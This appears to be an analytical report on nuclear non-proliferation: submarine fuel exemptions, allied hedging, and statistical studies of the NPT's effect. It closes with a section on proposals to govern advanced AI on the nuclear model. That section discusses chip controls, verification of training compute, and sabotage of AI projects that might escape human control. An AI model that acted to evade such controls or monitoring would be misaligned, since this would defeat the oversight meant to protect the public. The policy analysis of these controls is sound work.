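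South Korean officials present the submarines as a contribution to the alliance, and supporters say they would help track North Korean submarines. Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Such talk makes it harder to believe that enrichment is only for reactor fuel. South Korea also has a lot to lose, since nuclear power supplies about 30 per cent of its electricity and it imports all of its enriched uranium.

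### The submarine exemption

The NPT requires safeguards only on peaceful nuclear activities, so it doesn't require them on a submarine's reactor, which is military but not a weapon. When governments drafted the treaty, some non-nuclear states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban.

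The state must tell the IAEA what it plans, promise not to use the material in a weapon, and show that its plan does not break any promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The two sides then agree on how long the exemption lasts and what the state reports, which must include the total amount and composition of the exempt material. Normal inspection resumes once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency cannot approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified information about it.

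No state has used the exemption yet. Three now plan to, or to use an equivalent clause.

| Country | Fuel | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Weapon-grade uranium | The United States and Britain, which will supply it in sealed reactors |
| Brazil | Low-enriched uranium | Brazil, from enrichment to finished fuel |
| South Korea | Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less | An unnamed foreign supplier enriches it, and South Korea makes the fuel |

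Australia is buying nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with the United States and Britain. Their reactors will contain highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. Australia would struggle to use it because it would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel chemically, and it has promised not to build the plants for that. Brazil's planned submarine will use much less enriched fuel, but Brazil has its own centrifuges and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. It began talks with the IAEA in 2022 on safeguards for the submarine's fuel.

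South Korea's plan would become more worrying if the country also gained an enrichment plant. By the IAEA's figure, about 127 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent contain enough uranium-235 for one weapon. Enriching that uranium to 90 per cent would take only about 500 separative work units, but South Korea could not do it without centrifuges. Negotiators will also have to settle where the exemption starts. If it covers the factory that makes the fuel, inspectors would lose track of the uranium while it is still powder or metal, which is much easier to divert than a finished reactor core.

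South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to discuss an Article 14 arrangement, and the first technical meeting took place on 8 October. At the agency's board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador, Li Song, objected, saying that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate (Cho, *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*). The IAEA's director general would send any finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", which does not specify whether the board could reject it.

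The text of Article 14 supports the American position on who negotiates. China also has an interest in delaying submarines that might operate near its coast. But other countries have a stake in the terms, because others will ask for whatever Australia and South Korea get. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned naval reactors.

### Japan

Japan already has what South Korea is asking for, including enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that the United States has also consented in advance to Japan reprocessing used fuel for civilian power. Government policy is to reduce the 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium held in the country and to separate only as much as reactors can use. Few of Japan's reactors can burn plutonium fuel, so the stock has fallen slowly.

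Japan's own rules are stricter than the NPT. A 1955 law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and since 1967 governments have promised not to possess or make nuclear weapons or let them into the country. In December 2025 Japanese media quoted an unnamed security official in the prime minister's office as saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government spokesman said its policy had not changed. Horovitz and Schneider report more public debate and closer nuclear consultations with Washington, but no sign that Japan plans to build a bomb.

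Few countries without nuclear weapons could build one sooner than Japan, which has had the ability for decades. Its record is the best evidence that being able to build weapons doesn't have to lead to building them. Japan's enrichment and reprocessing plants also set an awkward precedent for Washington, which now has to explain to other allies why they cannot have the same.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". His foreign minister said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran got one. The energy minister says the country's nuclear programme will be peaceful. The *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence has told Congress that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out a weapons programme, according to UNN's *U.S. intelligence assesses that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing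 nuclear*.

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement. The Arms Control Association's reading of the text gives these terms:

- The two governments will study for two years whether to enrich uranium in the kingdom.
- If they then agree in writing, enrichment can start at up to 5 per cent. Going up to 20 per cent requires a second study.
- Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. The IAEA gets extra access, but only to sites where the two countries work together.
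- Two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain secret.

One option is a "black box", an enrichment plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The association warns that information could leak, or that the Saudi government could seize the plant in a crisis. If the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it alone or with another country after ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

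Supporters say that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. This is plausible for reactors, because the United States no longer dominates that market. It is less plausible for enrichment, because neither country has offered the kingdom that technology, and since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have generally made the Additional Protocol a condition of selling it. Saudi Arabia also has little commercial reason to enrich. It has no power reactors, and the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency have reported that its known uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

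The agreement does not put Saudi Arabia close to building a bomb, and the United States could still refuse to approve enrichment. The precedent it sets for other countries will cause problems sooner. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but that agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. American negotiators will also find it harder to insist that Iran not enrich uranium at all.

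The day after announcing the deal, Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the agreement's text does not mention this condition. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants a clear path to a Palestinian state first. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month but said the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

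Saudi Arabia may have a quicker option through the mutual defence pact it signed with Pakistan in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that the pact made his country's nuclear capabilities available to the Saudis, then said nuclear weapons were not part of it. Pakistan has never joined the NPT, so Article I does not stop it from handing over a weapon, but Article II forbids Saudi Arabia from accepting one. Pakistani weapons on Saudi soil under Pakistani control would be harder to call a breach, since NATO defends its nuclear sharing on the same grounds.

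### Poland, the rest of Europe and Turkey

In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Polish leaders have mostly sought protection under other countries' nuclear weapons, which is realistic for a country with no power reactors. A Polish bomb programme would also violate European safeguards rules and jeopardise Poland's plan to build an American-designed nuclear power station.

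In March 2026 France launched a nuclear initiative with Britain, Germany, Poland, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden, and Norway joined in May. The partners will consult on nuclear matters, take part in exercises and visit French nuclear sites, and French nuclear-capable aircraft may rotate through their bases, but France does not share control of its weapons. Britain already commits its nuclear forces to NATO's defence, but it relies on American-made missiles, so its protection would be less dependable than France's after a break with Washington.

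A French nuclear guarantee depends on allies believing that a French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw, and France elects a new president in April 2027. Horovitz and Schneider report that politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are asking whether they might eventually need nuclear options independent of both the United States and France. Horovitz and Schneider found no evidence of technical preparations in any of these countries. Germany would face an extra legal obstacle because it also renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty on its reunification.

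In 2019, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was told it could not have them. His government has not since begun enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Russia is building Turkey's first nuclear power station and supplies its fuel, and American nuclear bombs are widely believed to be at a Turkish airbase. A bomb programme would put Turkey's relationships with both countries at risk.

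### Do alliances still hold countries back?

Horovitz and Schneider argue that American guarantees have reduced the demand for nuclear weapons for half a century, and that growing doubts about them now threaten the NPT. Anderson and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023, blaming relative American decline and domestic political polarisation. Guarantees have to last for decades, but allies can no longer assume that the next president will honour them. *Durable institution under fire* extends the argument to the whole regime, which it describes as having grown under superpower cooperation and then American dominance. If this is right, the regime's past success is weak evidence that it will succeed in future.

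Sceptics reply that protection was never the only restraint. A government that sought the bomb would still face sanctions, lost trade and probably political opposition at home, where many officials and voters regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate. It would also be vulnerable to attack while it built them. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and Russia or North Korea could threaten to do the same to a neighbour.

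A weaker alliance would reduce some of these drawbacks, because an ally that has already lost American protection has less to fear from angering the United States. But the danger during a build-up would grow. Poland would need American protection most in the years before its first bomb was ready, and starting a programme might end that protection.

This helps to explain why allies are hedging or looking for a second protector. Enrichment plants would shorten the dangerous period before a country has its first bomb, and French aircraft might help protect the country during it. Neither requires leaving the NPT. So far the evidence favours the sceptics, because doubts about Washington have led to speeches, consultations and submarine plans but no known weapons programme. That could change quickly if the United States withdrew its troops from South Korea or failed to defend a NATO member under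 attack.

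## Measuring how much the treaty prevented

If American alliances weaken, the NPT will have to restrain more governments on its own, so it matters how much proliferation it has prevented so far. This is hard to measure because governments that want nuclear weapons have a reason to stay out of the treaty, while those that don't want them give up nothing by joining and gain access to nuclear technology and the goodwill of other members. Only one member has announced its withdrawal and built a bomb, but if most members did not want one when they joined, that record is weak evidence that the treaty works.

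Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look effective even when it has no effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and 20 do, and half of the interested states start a programme whether or not they have joined the treaty. Suppose also that 78 of the uninterested states join, but only 4 of the interested ones. Two of the 82 members then start programmes, or about 2 per cent, compared with 8 of the 18 non-members, or 44 per cent. Comparing these rates would make the treaty appear to have cut the risk by a factor of 18.

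Researchers call this problem selection. According to CSIS, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the NPT is an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause. Selection does affect the related regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America and Africa. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied all 109 states that could join one of these treaties and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify.

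### Thirteen studies, sixteen programmes

Since the early 2000s, political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries, usually by treating each country in each year as one observation and testing which characteristics go with having a weapons programme. Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) found that states with dangerous rivals were more interested in the bomb, while those with a great power's protection or close ties to the world economy were less interested. Jo and Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) found that NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

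A later review, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 13 studies of the treaty's effect. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This split is weak evidence either way, because the studies draw on the same small set of cases and the six favourable results may partly reflect selection.

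In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts only 16 states that have had an active weapons programme since 1968, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states.

| | Belonged to the NPT during at least part of the programme | Outside the NPT throughout the programme |
|---|---|---|
| States | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan, Yugoslavia | Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden |
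| Built a bomb | North Korea, after announcing its withdrawal | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Four of the seven states outside the treaty succeeded in building a bomb, compared with one of the nine members. The difference favours the treaty, but 16 cases are very few. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 16 states, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Membership also cannot explain the whole difference, because Israel had the bomb before the treaty took effect and India stayed out partly to keep the option of building one.

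Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers also disagree about which ones to count and when they began. Kaplow added Syria and Libya to Jo and Gartzke's list, counting Libya as seeking weapons from 1970 to 2003. CSIS warns that changes like these can alter a study's main findings.

### Comparing similar countries

The most careful attempt to deal with selection is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They used data for 1970 to 2000 and worked in three steps:

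1. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT by a given year, based on its other characteristics.
2. They matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and were alike in other ways.
3. They compared how often the matched members and non-members pursued nuclear weapons.

Suppose the model gives two countries each a 60 per cent chance of having joined by 1980, but only one had joined by then. Their attitudes to the bomb were presumably similar at the start, so the treaty is a more plausible explanation for any later difference. A country that was almost certain to join, such as a small island state with no enemies, has no close match outside the treaty and should carry little weight.

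Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14 per cent chance. That is nearly a sixfold difference. If each year were independent of the one before, the risk over 20 years would be:

1 − (1 − annual risk)^20

This gives a 20-year risk of about 75 per cent outside the treaty and 20 per cent inside it. Both figures are far too precise, and probably too high, because a state that is pursuing a bomb this year will usually still be pursuing it next year. In the extreme case, if the same 6.65 per cent of non-members pursued weapons every year and the others never did, the 20-year risk for non-members as a group would be only 6.65 per cent.

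Countries also differ in how likely they are to seek the bomb. If half the non-members had no interest in it and the other half had a 13.3 per cent chance of pursuing it each year, the average annual risk would still be 6.65 per cent. Even if each year's outcome were independent of the others, only 47 per cent of non-members would pursue weapons at some point in the 20 years.

Turning the estimate into a number of countries also requires assuming how many members it applies to. If it applies to all 186 non-nuclear members, the gap between the two annual rates implies that the treaty keeps about ten states from pursuing weapons in a typical year. But most of those members differ greatly from the states that stayed out of the treaty. If the estimate holds for only 40 of them, the number falls to about two.

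### What the matching can't see

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. It borrows the term "fundamentally unidentified questions" from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who use it for questions where the supposed cause is so entangled with other influences that the available data cannot separate them.

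Treaty members with very different intentions can look alike. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, or to get nuclear technology, and then found that inspections made a weapons programme too risky. A third group inherited membership from earlier governments and might like to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three have reason to say they never wanted a bomb.

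Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what researchers can observe. They calculated that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result, which makes minor omissions less of a concern. But a secret desire for the bomb is a major omission, because it directly affects whether a country tries to build one.

Hidden motives could also make the treaty look weaker than it is. South Korea ratified the NPT the same month it bought a plutonium plant from France. If such states join under pressure while still wanting a bomb, they raise the rate at which members seek weapons, even though the treaty may be slowing them down.

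The ideal test would assign treaty membership by lottery. The nearest substitute is what statisticians call an instrument, something that pushes countries into the treaty without otherwise affecting their interest in the bomb or their ability to build it. Suppliers' demands that buyers join the treaty don't qualify, because buying a reactor also brings a country closer to a bomb. Canada, for example, made South Korea ratify before selling it a reactor, and the Soviet Union reportedly did the same with North Korea. CSIS thinks someone may yet find a better instrument.

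### The usual explanations predict badly

The explanations that compete with the treaty have statistical problems of their own. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 factors that earlier studies had treated as important causes. He used three methods:

- Extreme bounds analysis repeats a test with many combinations of other factors, to see whether a result survives.
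- Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest.
- Random forests split the data again and again in search of combinations of factors that a simpler model would miss.

Most of the 31 factors did not strongly explain where proliferation had happened, and even fewer improved predictions of where it would happen.

Bell accepts that a weak correlation doesn't prove that one of these factors has no effect, as Solingen and Malnight note in their largely approving reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023). The measure may be poor. A count of military disputes, for instance, does not record how threatened a country's leaders felt. The effect may also change over time. Kaplow notes in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most studies assume the causes were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology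 has become easier to get and the non-proliferation regime did not exist in 1945.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's data end in 2000, before North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the attacks on Iran. The treaty may restrain states less now than it did then.

### Does good behaviour spread?

Kaplow's earlier study addresses a narrower question and compares NPT members only with one another, which avoids some of the selection problem. He thinks each government will tolerate a certain amount of cheating by others before it stops complying itself. In 1962 the United Nations asked governments what would make them give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too.

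Using data from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members were more likely to pursue weapons when the number of members doing so had risen over the previous three years. Each additional violator was associated with roughly double the odds that a given member had a programme, even after he accounted for wars, rivals, alliances and type of government.

The method itself may produce part of this result. From Kaplow's description, the measure seems to count every member with a programme, including the one whose behaviour he is trying to explain. A state that starts a programme would then worsen the regime's record and appear to respond to it in the same year. Because there are so few violators, this could affect the result considerably. Outside events can also change several countries' behaviour at once, as the end of the Cold War did.

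Kaplow's findings about inspections raise a similar doubt. A member was less likely to pursue weapons when more members had full safeguards agreements, and more likely when more members had the looser small quantities protocol. He concludes that strong inspections reassure everyone. That is plausible for inspections in a rival country, but it's hard to believe that Iraq or Libya cared what countries with no nuclear industry had signed. The share of members with safeguards agreements rose from 55 per cent in 1995 to 87 per cent in 2010, and many other things changed in those years that could explain the findings.

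Japan is better evidence for his theory, and he uses it again in *Compliance* (2022), a chapter of his book on the regime. After China's first test, secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear options into the early 1970s, and officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could push Japan towards its own bomb. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. A defence study in 1994–95 again rejected nuclear weapons, partly because of the harm a breakdown of the regime would do. So at least one highly capable state weighed what other states were doing, although it also had American protection.

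Kaplow also argues that a treaty could be useful even if it only sorted states by their intentions. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, he scores countries by how many of the regime's agreements they have joined and how much inspection they accept, a record other governments can use to judge whom to worry about. He finds that among states that pursue weapons, those with better records are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites. This could help governments focus on the most dangerous cases, but a state that planned to cheat could also gain leniency by signing agreements over time.

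### American pressure and protection

US policy is the main alternative explanation for the restraint credited to the treaty. US sanctions have a poor record against countries that already had weapons programmes, including Pakistan and North Korea. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that this record is misleading because the threat of sanctions deterred other countries from starting programmes. He argues that after Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on American trade or protection no longer started them. Those that still did had little to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed usually failed.

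Kaplow's list of programmes fits this well. The last five states to start or restart one were Iran, North Korea, Romania, Yugoslavia and Syria, and none was an American ally at the time. South Korea and Taiwan, which were far more exposed to American pressure, had started theirs before the late 1970s, although Taiwan kept working in secret until Washington made it stop in 1988. Still, Miller's evidence again consists of things that did not happen, and the treaty was gaining members in the same period.

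Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, judges coercion less favourably. The study examines what led countries already seeking nuclear weapons to scale back their programmes between 1945 and 2012. Lasting offers of cooperation worked best, while threats and punishment were the most likely to speed a programme up. Petrovics argues that an offer of nuclear cooperation also reassures a frightened government, while a threat confirms its reasons for wanting a bomb.

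This doesn't contradict Miller, because a penalty that deters some governments from starting a programme may not make others give one up. But Petrovics's study also has a selection problem, since governments tend to save force and heavy sanctions for the most stubborn cases. The study also describes Syria as doubling down after the 2007 attack on its reactor, although the raid ended Syria's only known weapons project.

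American policy also affected how large and visible arsenals became. Anderson and colleagues note that when the United States could not stop a country from getting the bomb, it tried to limit the arsenal's growth or keep the arsenal hidden. A study that records only whether a state has a programme will miss these effects.

Alliances are harder to assess than sanctions. Kaplow found that members with a defence pact with a nuclear-weapon state were more likely to pursue the bomb, although extended deterrence should make them less likely to do so. The likely reason is that countries under threat seek allies and also think about weapons, as South Korea and Taiwan did. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) offers another explanation, based on the level of threat, a state's strength relative to its enemies and the protection it gets from allies. It argues that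 an ally's protection reduces the need for a bomb when it is reliable, but can also shield a country from attack while it builds one. An unreliable ally may therefore be worse for non-proliferation than a reliable one or none.

The treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of American power because the United States recruited so many of the members. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that American diplomacy, rewards and threats explain how and when states joined. Miller, who reviews the book in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), finds this compelling but thinks she understates coercion. If Gibbons is right, some of the apparent effect of NPT membership in the statistics is due to American pressure. Another reviewer, Tom Sauer, doubts that a rise from five nuclear-armed states to nine is a success.

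### Politics at home

Some scholars think that the demand for nuclear weapons was low all along. Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes because these would deter both, while leaders whose supporters profit from a closed economy have less to lose. Her explanation fits Argentina and Brazil. She and Malnight report that since the 1970s, decisions to abandon nuclear weapons have been strongly associated with decisions to join the global economy.

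The theory is difficult to test because it depends on what a ruling coalition wants, which trade figures don't measure. Solingen and Malnight give the example of Park Chung-hee, who turned South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, when it still traded very little. But Park doesn't fit the theory neatly, since he started a weapons programme several years later. He gave it up under pressure, partly because he needed foreign reactors and credit. India is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it began opening its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

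In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues instead that the decision to build a bomb usually takes a leader who both fears a particular enemy and is intensely proud of the nation's ability to stand up to it. Few leaders combine the two, which would explain why so many countries capable of building a bomb have not done so. The theory fits Bhutto's Pakistan after the defeat of 1971 rather well, but it is less useful for prediction, because an outsider may recognise such a leader only after the programme has begun.

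Both theories allow the treaty a secondary effect. CSIS notes that membership can strengthen domestic groups with a stake in compliance, such as nuclear power station operators, who would lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government cheated. The trade-minded leaders Solingen describes have more to fear from a weapons programme because the treaty makes it a breach of a promise to their trading partners.

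### How hard it is to build one

Technical difficulty is the simplest explanation for the restraint, but it cannot explain most of it, because dozens of states could build a bomb and haven't. It clearly mattered in some countries. Libya, for example, spent two decades buying equipment and enriched nothing. But R. Scott Kemp wrote in 2014, as Petrovics recounts, that technology which was "exotic" half a century earlier was now "pedestrian", and the Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* says technical barriers are still eroding. If difficulty had been the main restraint, weapons programmes should have become more common as these barriers fell. Instead, the 1990s were the first decade of the nuclear age in which no country started one.

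The spread of nuclear power has not led to the weapons proliferation that many people feared. A civilian programme gives a country trained staff and useful equipment, but Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Kaplow found that members that received more IAEA help with nuclear fuel technology were more likely to pursue weapons, which seems to conflict with Miller's argument. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for that kind of help, so its ambitions may have led to the requests rather than resulted from them.

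### Dividing the credit

Most NPT members probably never came close to wanting a bomb, because they faced no threat that called for one or their leaders had other priorities. The treaty did little to keep these states from building one beyond reassuring them about their neighbours. Programmes such as Libya's failed mainly because of technical difficulty, though export controls contributed.

American pressure and protection can be credited with the largest share of nuclear restraint among capable allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty made that pressure easier to apply, because Washington could ask its allies to keep a promise they had made to all the treaty's members. It also meant that an ally forgoing nuclear weapons could expect its neighbours to do the same, which evidently mattered to Japan.

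The case that the treaty itself prevented proliferation is strongest for members that wanted a bomb or might have come to want one. To build one, they had to hide from inspectors, as Iraq did, or withdraw openly, as North Korea did. Either choice made the attempt slower or more dangerous, and some governments surely decided against it for that reason, though nobody can count them. If about 40 members resembled the states that stayed out, Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate implies that about two more countries would have been pursuing weapons at any one time without the treaty. Historically, only about a third of such programmes have produced a bomb. Over half a century, that suggests a handful of additional nuclear-armed states, far fewer than the difference between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine. With several of them in the Middle East or East Asia, even a handful could have made nuclear war considerably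 more likely.

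## Proposals to govern AI on the nuclear model, 2023–2026

Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and campaigners have borrowed parts of the non-proliferation regime for plans to control advanced AI. Most of the plans deal with compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and it comes from specialised chips that inspectors could count. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who gets hold of them can copy them as a file.

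The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by three of the company's leaders, came first. Three more detailed documents followed in 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recommends export controls and deterrence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, examines how governments could check whether others were keeping to an AI treaty.

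| Proposal | What is counted | Who inspects | What triggers a response | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability or compute above a threshold | A new international authority | Not specified | Every project above the threshold |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High-end chips | Export officials and intelligence agencies | Smuggling, or a rival's bid for dominance | Chip sellers and buyers by law, rival states only by threat |
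| Scher and colleagues | Chips, and the operations used in training | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Banned training or research, or hidden chips | All members, with pressure on outsiders |
| Baker and colleagues | Use of thousands of chips over months | Governments, using devices, interviews and intelligence | Left to the treaty | Left to the treaty |

### OpenAI's agency

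Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency could inspect AI systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. The three did not say where the threshold for oversight should lie, but they wanted no licences or audits below it. They also wanted individual countries, not the agency, to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

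This agency would have more power than the IAEA, whose inspectors report what they find but cannot forbid a government to run a reactor. Its power to restrict deployment would make it more like the national regulators that license nuclear power stations. The post does not explain what would happen to a country that refused inspection, although refusals have caused the IAEA some of its worst problems.

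OpenAI suggested that companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and they have done so to a small extent. Leading developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access to their models as their own staff have, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 newsletter article.

### Licensed chips and threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that old ones had been destroyed. These measures closely follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls. Unlike uranium, a chip could also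 estimate its own location from signal travel times to and from known landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

Model weights are harder to control. The three authors think that protecting them from a superpower's spies is implausible, and that trying would cripple American companies because they employ many Chinese researchers. They aim instead to keep weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They compare their plan to the NPT, which they say united the major powers in keeping fissile material from terrorists. However, the NPT restrains states, so Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons from non-state actors, is the closer precedent.

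Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" for relations between the major powers, naming it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country's AI project threatened to give it dominance or escape its control, rivals would disable the project. They might begin with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists and needs no treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance.

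The sabotage of rival AI projects described in "Superintelligence Strategy" only loosely resembles Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before the rival had attacked anyone. It is more like Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, or Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, which the paper cites. After the Osirak raid, Iraq built up a much larger programme in secret. "Superintelligence Strategy" answers that a giant data centre is very hard to hide or protect, since putting one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a good answer as long as superintelligence needs a giant data centre. Rivals would also have to know in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and the paper suggests inspections to help them tell a dangerous project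 from an ordinary commercial service.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so their draft treaty prohibits every member from building one. It has no exempt group like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

The draft limits training by the number of operations, or individual calculations, a computer performs. Members could train models freely with up to 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already passed that limit, with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft limits further training of models that existed before the treaty, many of them with published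 weights, to 10^23 operations.

Members would also have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared and inspected buildings. They would have 120 days to list these clusters, and would then have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The lists would serve much the same purpose as the reports on nuclear material that states send to the IAEA.

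The limit of 16 chips is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed, they would complete 10^22 operations in about a week, but they would need two years to complete 10^24. Like a long breakout time, this delay would give other countries a chance to notice.

The margin would not last if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate they would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and a single H100 could do work that had once taken 16. The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The NPT doesn't go nearly so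 far, since it lets members study and even practise enrichment.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It is modeled on the IAEA's board, but that board votes by majority, which is how it could report Iran to the Security Council in 2026 over Russian and Chinese objections. A two-member council that needs consensus is more like the Security Council with its vetoes, and might be just as unable to act if one member were suspected of a violation. The draft partly allows for this by letting each country run its own checks on the other.

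Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then action to disrupt their projects. Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips and could face the same treatment. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, just as it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar case for prohibition in Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that governments could monitor a ban because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. He also answers doubts about cooperation by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is little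 evidence of how well non-proliferation has worked, because the states that have had the bomb all along have not used it either.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not whether it is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. In a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would have to confirm both that declared uses of large-scale compute were as described and that there were no undeclared ones. The IAEA has had the same two tasks for nuclear material since its reforms of the 1990s.

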